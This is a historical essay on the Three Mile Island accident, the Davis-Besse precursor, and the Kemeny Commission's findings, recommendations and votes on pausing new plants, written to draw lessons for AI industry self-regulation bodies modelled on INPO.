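# Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and what they offer AI industry bodies

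## Nuclear power and its regulation in the United States before 1979

The Three Mile Island accident was the partial meltdown of a reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. It was the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Within nine months it had led to a presidential commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the companies that own nuclear plants set operating standards and inspect one another. INPO's record bears on whether companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) could police one another's safety in a similar way. Judging that requires a rough understanding of how a reactor works, who ran the plants in 1979, and how those companies made money.

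### How a reactor makes electricity, and why it needs cooling after shutdown

Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, compares a nuclear power plant to a teakettle. The plant boils water, and the steam turns a turbine that drives a generator. A coal plant works in much the same way but gets its heat from a different source.

Nuclear power comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus splits into two smaller radioactive atoms, giving off energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The reactor that failed, TMI-2, was the second of two on Three Mile Island. Its core held about 100 tons of uranium in small pellets, stacked inside 36,816 fuel rods, which were thin metal tubes about 12 feet long. Operators control the power by sliding control rods, which absorb neutrons,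 into or out of the core. With all of them in place, the chain reaction stops. In an emergency, the magnets that hold up the control rods release them, and they drop into the core.

TMI-2 was a pressurized-water reactor, which moves heat through separate loops of water. In the first loop, pumps push water through the core at about 2,155 pounds per square inch, nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, so that it gets very hot without boiling. The hot water then passes through tubes in a steam generator and heats the water of a second loop outside them. That water boils into steam, which drives the turbine, condenses and returns to the steam generator. A third loop cools the condensers and releases its heat through the cooling towers, whose white plumes are ordinary water vapor. In normal operation, only the first loop is radioactive.

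The first loop includes a tank, the pressurizer, that holds water with steam above it. Heating or cooling this water raises or lowers the pressure in the whole loop. If the pressure rises too high (at TMI-2, to 2,255 pounds per square inch), a relief valve on top of the tank opens to lower it and should close again once the pressure has dropped.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the atoms left over from fission are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, put this decay heat, just after TMI-2 shut down, at 6 percent of the heat from fission; Walker gives a peak of about 7 percent for reactors in general. Operators cannot turn off this heat, and there is enough of it that water has to keep flowing over the core long after the reactor has stopped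 producing power.

If water escapes faster than pumps replace it, steam eventually surrounds the top of the core and the temperature climbs. At roughly 2,200°F (1,200°C), the metal of the fuel rods starts to react with the steam. The reaction damages the rods, frees some of the radioactive material inside them and produces hydrogen, which can explode. At about 5,200°F (2,900°C), the uranium fuel melts, which is called a meltdown. If enough of it melts, it can burn through the steel vessel around the core and release large amounts of radioactive material into the building outside.

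Designers had built in several defenses against this. An emergency system could pour about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into a leaking first loop. The metal of the fuel rods trapped radioactive material, the steel vessel and its closed loop of pipes held whatever escaped from the rods, and a containment building with concrete walls four feet thick surrounded everything. A power reactor also cannot explode like an atomic bomb, but in a 1975 Harris poll that Walker cites, 39 percent of respondents believed that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", and another 37 percent were not sure. A company whose reactor got into trouble would also have to deal with that belief.

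### Who owned, designed and licensed the plants

In 1954 Congress ended the federal government's monopoly on civilian nuclear energy and let private companies own reactors under federal license. Electric utilities were to run the reactors, but they were slow to take this up because coal and oil were cheap and nobody had shown that reactors could be profitable. Manufacturers also held back until Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident. In 1963 General Electric tried to overcome the utilities' hesitation by offering a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, a price at which it expected to lose money. Westinghouse, its main rival, responded with its own fixed-price offers.

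Utilities ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, then 68 from 1966 to 1968, and 44 in 1973 alone. Reactor designs also grew larger. By the late 1960s vendors were selling designs of up to 1,100 megawatts, though the industry had no experience operating any above 200 megawatts.

The boom in American reactor orders ended well before the accident at Three Mile Island. After the oil embargo of 1973, fuel prices and interest rates rose, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecasters had expected. Utilities ordered only 11 reactors from 1975 to 1978, and new orders had nearly stopped by 1979.

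The boom nonetheless left a large industry behind it. The Kemeny Commission counted 72 operating reactors and another 92 plants with construction permits, which would have roughly tripled the country's nuclear capacity once completed. According to a federal report, *Nuclear Power Costs and Subsidies* (June 1979), nuclear plants were supplying about 13 percent of the nation's electricity at the start of that year. Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona and a member of the commission, put the number of utilities running reactors at about 40. On average, each ran fewer than two, so a typical utility saw few faults first-hand and had to learn about the rest from others. Babbitt also complained that regulators had let any utility that wanted a reactor have one, however small or unsophisticated the utility.

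General Public Utilities, a New Jersey holding company, owned TMI-2 through three subsidiaries, one of which, Metropolitan Edison, operated it. Babcock & Wilcox, the smallest of the four American reactor vendors, supplied the reactor and its steam system. Burns and Roe, a separate engineering firm, designed the rest of the plant. The utility was legally responsible for everything from design to operator training, but the commission found that some utilities relied heavily on their suppliers and the federal regulator for the necessary expertise.

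In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was only four years old. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had been responsible since 1954 for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. By the early 1970s critics considered the AEC too close to the industry, while the industry considered it overzealous. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and split its work between a new energy research agency, which took over development, and the NRC, which took over licensing and safety. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 under five commissioners, and nearly all of its staff of about 2,000 came from the AEC's regulatory side.

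Writers disagree about how much the split changed. The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, promised to act as an umpire. Tomain (1986), in *Law and Policy in the Activist State*, an article highly critical of nuclear policy, argues that the agency went on promoting nuclear power until the accident. In his account, the conflict between promotion and safety moved into the licensing process, where strict safety rules made plants more expensive and so discouraged the investment that licensing was supposed to bring about. Walker, writing as a historian employed by the NRC, is less critical and points out that even the AEC often went against the industry's wishes. But the split probably did not fully change the regulators' habits, since the Kemeny Commission, after hearing testimony under oath, also reported that some of the AEC's promotional outlook survived in the NRC.

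A plant needed a construction permit and then, after a further safety review, an operating license. The AEC gave TMI-2 its construction permit in December 1969 with some safety issues still open, and the NRC gave it an operating license in February 1978. By the end of the 1970s, planning, building and starting up a plant took ten or eleven years, so a utility had to commit a great deal of money long before it sold any power from the plant.

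### How utilities earned their money

The states, not the NRC, regulated electricity rates. The U.S. Supreme Court later confirmed this division in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The federal government alone regulated nuclear safety, while the states kept their authority over rates, land use, the need for new plants and the type of plant to build.

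A utility normally had a monopoly in its own region. A household in Metropolitan Edison's territory could not switch to a competitor with a better safety record. In return for the monopoly, a state commission set the company's rates. In simplified form the calculation went like this:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the capital the company has invested in its plants and equipment, less depreciation. TMI-2 cost about $700 million. If a commission allowed an illustrative return of 10 percent, a plant of that price would at first add $70 million a year to what the company could collect from its customers, on top of its running costs. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson suggested in 1962 that this formula gives a utility a reason to build too much, since it earns more when it invests more. Tomain applies the point to reactors and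 adds that the customers paid for the excess.

A plant had to be in commercial operation before it could enter the rate base. Metropolitan Edison declared TMI-2 in commercial operation on 30 December 1978, and doing so before the year ended secured the company certain rate and tax benefits. Walker stresses that this declaration was entirely separate from the NRC's judgment of whether the plant was safe.

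Utilities did not compete for customers in the way that carmakers or software companies do. If a utility in Ohio ran its reactor better than Metropolitan Edison did, Metropolitan Edison lost no business, and it could warn the Ohio company about a faulty valve without giving away an advantage. Many utilities also sold one another surplus power over connected grids. Competition was fierce among the reactor vendors, and General Electric and Westinghouse together lost hundreds of millions of dollars on their fixed-price plants.

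Without competition, the market did not force out bad operators. Babbitt observed that badly managed utilities "suffer financial problems but somehow survive". It is also unclear whether the rate system encouraged safety. The Kemeny Commission said that the way states calculated rate bases, combined with some of the NRC's own rules, may in some instances have deterred utilities and their suppliers from proposing safety improvements.

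### Self-regulation, near misses and two kinds of alarm

INPO is an example of self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members, with or without the backing of a government regulator. INPO has had that backing from the start, from a regulator with the power to license plants, so it has never had to regulate the nuclear industry alone. A trade association that only promotes its industry does not count as self-regulation in this sense.

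Much of what such a body can learn comes from near misses, events that caused little or no harm but could have caused much more. Well-informed people can differ widely when they estimate what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong. Two members of the Kemeny Commission disagreed in this way about Three Mile Island itself. Russell Peterson, the president of the National Audubon Society, called it a "near-miss" and expected a much worse accident somewhere, sometime. Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering, maintained that the containment building would have protected the public even if the core had melted completely.

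Accident-triggered alarm is public and political alarm that follows an actual event. Investigators can reconstruct the event, add up its costs and name the companies involved. Warning-triggered alarm follows predictions of harm that has not happened yet, so people can still argue about whether the harm will come, and a company can ask why it should pay to prevent it.

Warnings about nuclear power had caused alarm in the United States for years before 1979, as critics argued over whether emergency cooling would work. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near accident at a Californian reactor, opened in more than six hundred theaters on 16 March 1979. A utility executive dismissed it as having "no scientific credibility". The accident at TMI-2 began twelve days after the film opened, and dismissing such concerns was no longer enough.

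The two kinds of alarm overlap. TMI-2 was an accident that wrecked an expensive reactor, but much of the fear it caused was about what might have happened next. Still, the distinction matters for AI, where companies have been forming safety bodies since 2023, and are planning another in late 2026, while competing hard for the same customers. Can an industry build something like INPO in response to warnings alone, or does it take an accident? And how much of INPO's record depended on local monopolies and a federal licensing agency, neither of which AI companies can simply copy?

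## The Three Mile Island accident and the warnings that preceded it

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, TMI-2 was running at 97 percent of full power. A crew was trying to clear a clogged pipe in one of the polishers, machines that remove dissolved minerals from the water on its way to the steam generators. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked the polishers' valves, and the valves closed. The Kemeny Commission found that water had leaked into these lines at least twice before and the utility had not corrected the problem. At 36 seconds past four, the pumps that fed the steam generators began to stop.

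### From a stopped pump to a melting core

For a few seconds the plant's automatic systems worked as designed. The turbine shut down. With no fresh water reaching the steam generators, the first loop heated up, its pressure rose, and the relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open instead, and for 2 hours and 22 minutes the core's cooling water drained out through it.

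A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had shut. The utility had installed this light after a relief valve stuck open at TMI-2 a year earlier, but it showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, later testified that he would have liked "to have thrown away the alarm panel".

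Two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If they had kept running at that rate, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. A few minutes later the other operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump off and cut the flow from the second to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Frederick was following his training. TMI-2 had no instrument that measured how much water was in the reactor vessel, so operators judged it by the water level in the pressurizer. If that level was high, they assumed the rest of the loop was full. Their instructors had also taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam at the top they would struggle to control the pressure and might damage the system. The level was now rising fast, so Frederick concluded that the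 emergency pumps were adding too much water.

The pressurizer level was misleading because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As water and steam escaped, the pressure in the loop dropped until the water around the core began to boil, between five and six minutes into the accident. The steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. So the level kept rising while the core was losing water, and the operators responded by draining off even more.

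There were other signs of a leak. The pipe leading away from the relief valve reached 285°F, and one written procedure required operators to close a backup valve, the block valve, once that pipe passed 130°F. But the pipe had been hotter than that for weeks because of a slight leak, and the operators had got used to it. At 4:11 an alarm signaled that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building. A separate problem had also distracted the operators. For the first eight minutes, two closed valves had kept the backup water supply from reaching the steam generators, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that indicated the valves were closed. The commission concluded that this made no significant difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

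Shortly after 5:00, the four large pumps that drove water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared that the shaking would break something, and by 5:41 they had turned off all four. The water level then fell below the top of the core, and the metal of the fuel rods began reacting with steam and producing hydrogen. At 6:22 the operators finally closed the block valve. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea this was, and Frederick at one point testified that he and his colleagues had run out of other things to try.

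Closing the valve stopped the leak, but nobody turned the emergency cooling back up for almost another hour. By 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. Steady emergency cooling resumed at 8:26 and took about two hours to cover the core again. Late that morning the operators lowered the pressure in another attempt to regain control, which uncovered part of the core a second time. At 1:50 p.m. hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, which held. People in the control room heard a thud but took it for a ventilation damper slamming shut, and they attributed the jump on the pressure chart to a faulty instrument. That evening the operators restarted one of the large pumps, and water flowed steadily through the core.

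The commission believed that little fuel had melted. It cited an NRC study that put the amount between zero and a few tons, out of about 100 tons in the core, but cautioned that nobody could be sure until someone examined the core. Workers did not remove the top of the reactor vessel until July 1984 or start removing fuel until October 1985, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. About half of the core had in fact melted, as an earlier edition of the backgrounder reported. Some of the molten material had reached the bottom of the steel vessel. But according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, an industry account, most of it stayed in the core region, and an international project that began sampling the vessel in 1988 found much less damage than anticipated.

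These findings gave some support to both Peterson and Pigford, the commissioners who had disagreed over how close the accident came to disaster. Far more of the core had melted than either could have known in 1979, but the vessel had held it.

### Davis-Besse and the unheeded memorandum

Another crew had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The plant lost the water supply to a steam generator, and the relief valve opened and stuck open. Pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began in almost the same way as the accident at TMI-2.

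Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, and the core was undamaged. Someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, whereas the TMI-2 crew took well over two hours. The Davis-Besse reactor was also running at only 9 percent power with nearly new fuel, so there was little decay heat to remove. The near miss was especially useful because it showed the whole chain of failures while doing almost no harm.

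Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, and at least one engineer, Bert Dunn, understood what had nearly happened. Dunn managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox. In a memorandum to the company's licensing manager on 9 February 1978, he explained that a high pressurizer level had misled the operators while the reactor was still losing water (Dunn, 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*). At full power and with older fuel, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged.

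The memorandum also proposed a remedy. Operators should turn off the high-pressure emergency pumps in only two situations:

- the separate low-pressure emergency system had been delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and had done so steadily for about ten minutes; or
- the reactor's pressure had returned to normal and its temperature was normal or lower.

Neither was true at TMI-2 when Frederick cut the flow. The pressure was well below normal, and the low-pressure system was not supplying the core. An operator who knew Dunn's rule would have had a clear reason not to cut the flow, whatever the pressurizer level. This supports the commission's conclusion that the warning, if heeded, could have prevented the accident. Dunn called the matter "very serious" and sent copies to ten colleagues. Thirteen months later, when the valve stuck at TMI-2, Babcock & Wilcox had still not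 sent its customers any new instructions.

Others besides Dunn saw the danger. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of error, but the NRC did not notify the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, independently worked out that the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in April 1978 and took nine months to reply. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety also had the analysis, but again no warning went out.

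Relief valves like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island had done so nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had neither told its customers nor stressed the problem in its training courses. The Reactor Safety Study, a large government risk study from 1974, had also found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on, and could do just as much damage. By 1979 American reactors had run for a combined 400 years or more. The commission said that, judging by the study's probabilities, an accident like this one should have been expected in that time.

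A notice from Babcock & Wilcox might not have reached Faust and Frederick. At Three Mile Island, the people who first screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on what to look for. Passing a summary on to the right person could take months, and the member of the training department who received it often took several more months to read it. Operators had one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants. A direct order to change an emergency procedure would have been harder to overlook than a routine summary, so the commission's conclusion probably stands. But the supplier failed to send the information and the plant was poorly prepared to use it, and INPO's system for sharing operating experience would later have to deal with both problems.

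The commission blamed these lapses on attitudes and organization across the industry and the NRC, rather than on a few careless people. The lapses also show that a warning can fail to spread even among companies that do not compete. Babcock & Wilcox's own customers would have benefited from Dunn's advice, but nobody was responsible for making sure they received it.

### The days of alarm

The public first heard of the accident from WKBO, a music station in nearby Harrisburg, whose traffic reporter had picked up emergency radio chatter. The station's 8:25 a.m. newscast reported a problem with a pump and no danger to the public. The mayor of Harrisburg learned about the accident 50 minutes later, when a radio station in Boston called to ask what he was doing about it.

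Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, soon lost the trust of officials and reporters. Its public relations staff kept denying until noon that any radiation had left the site, even after a state official had told the press about a small release. That morning Lieutenant Governor William Scranton announced that everything was under control. By 4:30 p.m. he was saying that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe". The commission found that the utility had played down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. It also found that many officials were themselves confused, and it did not find a systematic cover-up.

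Thursday was calmer, and an NRC inspector told reporters that the danger to people off the island was over. That evening he received an analysis of the reactor water, which showed that the core was much more badly damaged than he had thought.

The evacuation scare on Friday came largely from a coincidence. At 7:10 a.m. a supervisor at the plant decided to relieve pressure in a tank by moving its gas to another tank, though he knew that leaky pipes would let some radiation out. A helicopter 130 feet above the plant's vent then measured 1,200 millirems an hour. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of radiation dose. People in the area normally received 100 to 125 millirems a year from natural sources.) At NRC headquarters in Maryland, an official had just estimated that the dose on the ground would also be 1,200 millirems an hour if other tanks, which he had heard were full, began venting.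 Within seconds someone in the room reported the helicopter reading.

Senior NRC staff took the matching numbers as confirmation. They did not check whether the measurement came from the ground or the air, or from inside or outside the plant. The report that the tanks were full was wrong. They told Pennsylvania to evacuate. The official who made the call seems to have chosen the distance of 10 miles downwind on his own. The head of the state's radiation bureau thought an evacuation was unnecessary and went to Governor Richard Thornburgh's office to argue against it.

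Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, then assured Thornburgh that nobody needed to evacuate. But one participant remembered that when Thornburgh asked about pregnant women and small children, Hendrie said he would get his own family out if they were in that position. Shortly after 12:30 p.m., Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area within five miles of the plant. Many others left too. A councilman in Goldsboro, a small town across the river, estimated that 90 percent of its residents had gone by Saturday evening. County officials had plans for moving the roughly 25,000 people within five miles of the plant. They now had to improvise plans for everyone within 20 miles, an area with 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

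Over the weekend, NRC officials began to worry about a hydrogen explosion. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel rods had collected in a bubble of about 1,000 cubic feet inside the reactor. It could not burn without oxygen, but radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the NRC's advisers calculated that enough oxygen for an explosion would build up within days. They had overlooked that when a reactor's water contains plenty of free hydrogen, the hydrogen combines with newly formed oxygen to make water again. Reactors of this type normally run with some hydrogen in the water, and the same reaction keeps oxygen from building up.

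An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had told the NRC on Thursday night that no excess oxygen was forming, and a colleague repeated it late on Saturday. Roger Mattson, who was leading the NRC's work on the problem, testified that the message never reached him. Despite national attention on the accident, this was the second time that a correct answer from Babcock & Wilcox did not reach the people who needed it.

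On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported that the bubble might explode in as little as two days. The reporter had read much of the story aloud to two NRC officials, who agreed that it was accurate, and it did reflect what the NRC believed. On Sunday, minutes before President Jimmy Carter landed at Harrisburg's airport to visit the plant, Mattson was in a hangar there arguing with another NRC expert, Victor Stello, who thought the calculations were wrong. By about three that afternoon Mattson agreed with Stello.

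The NRC did not announce its mistake. On Monday Harold Denton, its spokesman at the site, told reporters that the estimate of how fast oxygen was forming had been "too conservative". Mattson later explained that officials had wanted "some wiggle room in order to preserve credibility". Thornburgh withdrew his advice to pregnant women and preschool children on 9 April.

Walker also partly blames exaggerated reporting, while the commission judged that most coverage was balanced, with a few irresponsible exceptions. The most frightening news of the weekend, however, was a mistaken prediction from the regulator. A real accident started the alarm that led to a presidential commission, but warnings about what might happen next made that alarm much worse.

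### Radiation, cancer, stress and cost

Very little of the most dangerous material escaped. The commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's primary cooling loop alone. Much larger amounts of gases such as xenon and krypton escaped, but these disperse quickly and the body hardly absorbs them.

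The commission estimated that the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles received a total dose of about 2,000 person-rems, the sum of their individual doses. That is an average of 1 millirem each, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. The highest estimated dose to any member of the public was 70 millirems. Three plant workers received about 3 to 4 rems, slightly over the legal limit for a three-month period.

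Nobody had directly measured the effects of doses this low, so scientists estimated how many cancers they would cause by extrapolating from the known effects of much higher doses. One such projection gave an expected 0.7 cancer deaths among the 2 million people, an average added risk of about one in three million per person.

When a very large number of people each run a tiny independent risk, the number of deaths follows what mathematicians call a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is 0.7, the probability of exactly *k* deaths is

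P(*k*) = e^(−0.7) × 0.7^*k* / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k* (with 0! equal to 1). This gives:

| Additional cancer deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 or more | less than 0.1% |

So the accident was about as likely to cause at least one death as to cause none. Researchers could not detect the difference, because about 325,000 of the same 2 million people would eventually die of cancer for other reasons, and the commission said that this number could easily be 1,000 higher or lower. Other projections gave different averages, but in all of them the commission considered it practically certain that the accident would cause fewer than ten deaths.

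The U.S. Department of Energy now says that the accident caused no injuries, deaths or direct health effects, a stronger claim than this arithmetic supports. The NRC says more carefully that there were no detectable effects, and cites studies by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh. The Columbia researchers did find somewhat more cancer near the plant in the years after the accident, but doubted that radiation was the cause. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reanalyzed the Columbia data and disagreed. They found that cancer had risen more where the radioactive plume had probably passed, and argued that people there had received much higher doses than officially estimated. The Columbia team rejected this interpretation.

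The dispute is mainly about the doses. The commission acknowledged that the instruments measuring releases were deficient early in the accident, but maintained that it could still estimate doses reliably. Even if the true doses were ten times higher, the same method would predict about seven deaths, far too few to notice among 325,000. For radiation to explain the increase that Wing's team reported, the official doses would have to be wrong by much more than that, or low doses of radiation would have to be far more harmful than scientists generally assume. Neither is impossible, but the case for a large hidden toll is weak.

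The commission considered mental stress the most serious health effect. The stress was severe but mostly short-lived, and worst among people who lived within five miles of the plant or had preschool children. Among the plant's workers, the stress lasted for months.

The commission put the financial cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion, even if the utility could repair the reactor. The middle estimate in a study it commissioned included $966 million for replacement electricity until TMI-2 could run again, $306 million for repairs and $160 million for managing the emergency. The replacement electricity alone would cost more than the plant had cost to build. TMI-2 never ran again, and workers did not finish processing the contaminated water until August 1993.

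## The Kemeny Commission and the government's response

Carter set up the commission on 11 April 1979, two days after Thornburgh had withdrawn his advice to pregnant women and young children. In *Executive Order 12130* (1979), Carter gave the commission six tasks:

- assess the technical events and their causes;
- analyze the role of the utility;
- assess how well the NRC and other federal, state and local authorities had prepared for the emergency and responded to it;
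- evaluate how the NRC had licensed and inspected the plant and enforced its rules there;
- assess whether the public had received accurate and timely information;
- make recommendations.

Carter could appoint up to twelve members, none of whom could be full-time employees of the executive branch. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called the commission one of the most diverse groups he had ever worked with. Kemeny was a mathematician who had co-invented the programming language BASIC, and he served with Babbitt, Peterson and Pigford. The other eight members were Patrick Haggerty, a former head of the electronics company Texas Instruments; Lloyd McBride, president of the steelworkers' union; Harry McPherson, a lawyer who had worked in Lyndon Johnson's White House; Paul Marks, a physician; Carolyn Lewis, who taught journalism; Cora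 Marrett, a sociologist; Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons; and Anne Trunk, who lived near the plant in Middletown. Only Pigford and Taylor were nuclear specialists.

An executive order could not force private companies to testify, so Carter needed Congress to grant that power. On 21 May, Congress passed a law that let the commission issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, according to *Commission Operations and Methodology*, an appendix to the commission's report. The staff then took more than 150 depositions (formal sworn interviews). The commission had six months from its first meeting in late April to complete its report, which it delivered on 30 October.

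The sworn testimony was especially damaging to the NRC. McPherson read parts of it aloud the next day at a joint hearing of House and Senate subcommittees, which the U.S. Congress published as *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980). McPherson told the hearing that the NRC was more unmanaged than mismanaged. Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, had described himself as "nominally the chief executive officer". Victor Gilinsky, another commissioner, had said that he and his colleagues were "very much insulated" from licensing, where most of the important decisions were made.

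### What the commission concluded

The commission blamed the accident mainly on "people-related problems and not equipment problems", which Physics Today reported under the headline *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The safety equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. The commission blamed Frederick and Faust, but it also blamed the organizations that had designed their control room, written their procedures, trained them and licensed the plant.

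The operators' examination results support this broader reading. Kemeny told the U.S. Congress that the operators had scored well above the national average on the NRC's licensing examination, yet had testified that their training left them totally unprepared for the accident. If good operators were unprepared, average ones at other plants were probably no better prepared. The NRC set no minimum education for operators, and Marks pointed out that a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass the examination.

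The commission saw a "mindset" behind these failures. Nuclear plants had run for years without any evidence of harm to the public, and people in the industry and the NRC had come to take for granted that the plants were safe enough. The commission wanted them to assume instead that nuclear power is potentially dangerous, and to keep asking whether existing safeguards were sufficient.

Outsiders had reasoned in the same way. Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee, said at the hearing that before the accident he had begun to accept assurances about safety, because the industry had gone 400 reactor-years without a fatality. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that fatal accidents happened at random, on average once in every 400 reactor-years. The probability of seeing none in the first 400 would be

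P(0) = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

so a spotless record would not have been surprising. But with 72 reactors running, the same rate would mean a fatal accident about every five and a half years.

The mindset also affected which accidents regulators studied. They focused mainly on large pipe breaks, which drain the reactor so fast that only automatic equipment can respond in time. They assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could also survive a small leak. But a small leak develops slowly, so operators have time to intervene and can make the accident worse.

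The commission also found a lack of "closure". People raised safety questions and studied them for a while, but often nobody carried them through to a decision or told those who most needed the answer. At the hearing, McPherson gave an example from Babcock & Wilcox's handling of Dunn's warning. One employee asked another about the memorandum at a water cooler. The other answered "No problem", but they had different problems in mind.

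The commission's most important conclusion for the later history of self-regulation was that regulations alone cannot assure safety. The NRC's rules had become so long and complicated that utilities, suppliers and the NRC itself spent enormous effort on compliance and came to equate it with safety. The TMI-2 operators had passed the NRC's exams but did not understand what was happening in their reactor during the accident. The commission wanted a tougher regulator, but it believed that only a constant concern with safety among the people who ran the plants could provide what the rules did not.

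Pigford agreed with much of this but thought his colleagues had generalized too far. They had examined one utility, one reactor vendor and, to a limited extent, one engineering firm. As far as he knew, they had questioned only one other company, and only on a narrow point. He also argued that they could not observe "attitudes" directly. The commission had partly anticipated the objection by saying that its conclusions applied to the industry only to the extent that the institutions it had examined were typical. Pigford was right that the commission had little evidence about the rest of the industry, but several of the failures were not specific to Metropolitan Edison. Davis-Besse's crew had made the same mistake, and the NRC gave the same examination everywhere.

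### The recommendations

The main recommendations, by the people who would have to act on them, were these:

- The president and Congress should replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, whom the president could dismiss. They should also create an outside committee to oversee nuclear safety.
- The NRC, or its successor, should demand more of companies that want a license, review them regularly, and set public deadlines for resolving known safety questions. It should explain how it weighs safety against cost and settle doubts in favor of safety. As far as feasible, it should require new plants to be far from large populations.
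- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which the government had created that year, should take charge of emergency planning outside the plants. No plant should get an operating license until it had an approved state and local plan.
- Operators should learn the fundamentals at accredited training institutions before a utility trained them on a particular plant.
- Designers should put the most important readings on a single panel. Haggerty thought the accident would have been impossible if the control room had clearly displayed the reactor's temperature and pressure together.
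- State commissions should consider safety when they decide whether a utility can recover the cost of improvements from its customers.

The commission told the industry that it must "set and police its own standards of excellence". It called for a program that sets standards for management and operation and "conducts independent evaluations". It also said the industry should carry out "systematic gathering, review, and analysis of operating experience" at every plant and quickly share what it learned. These three tasks became INPO's main work.

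Babbitt argued that the commission had left out the hardest question about the industry: who should be allowed to run a reactor. He wanted the government to separate competent utilities from the rest, and he cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's proposal to hand all nuclear generation to a few specialized organizations. His colleagues lacked the time to study other utilities and did not take this up. Any self-regulation would therefore have to work across about 40 utilities whose management, in Babbitt's view, ranged from very good to very mediocre.

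### The votes on pausing new plants

The members disagreed most openly about whether the government should stop issuing construction permits for a time. They voted on several proposals, and adopting one took seven votes out of twelve. Two came within one vote:

| Issue no new construction permits until… | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| the president and Congress had considered the reports on the accident | 6 | 4 | 2 |
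| the NRC had adopted rules for siting plants away from large populations | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A stronger version of the first proposal failed with only four votes, and a flat two-year halt also failed. Eight of the twelve members, including Kemeny, voted for at least one version.

Kemeny said the members could agree on how to start a pause but not on how to end it. He did not vote for tying the pause to siting rules, because the existing NRC could have announced a new policy and lifted the pause. McPherson supported that version but rejected the first one, because nobody could say when Congress had "considered" a report. Jonathan Bingham, a congressman from New York, noted that both of the proposals that narrowly failed would have passed under House or Senate rules. Lewis complained that the members had drawn up their voting rules late. Kemeny replied that he had proposed an even stricter rule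 in August, requiring eight votes, and that the members had adopted the final rules unanimously.

They did agree unanimously on a recommendation Haggerty had written. Before issuing any construction permit or operating license, the NRC should check, case by case, whether the plant needed new safety improvements and whether the company was competent to run it, and require an approved emergency plan. Unlike the failed proposals, this one covered plants that utilities had nearly finished building. Taylor called it a very strong moratorium. McPherson answered that some absent members did not think they had voted for a moratorium.

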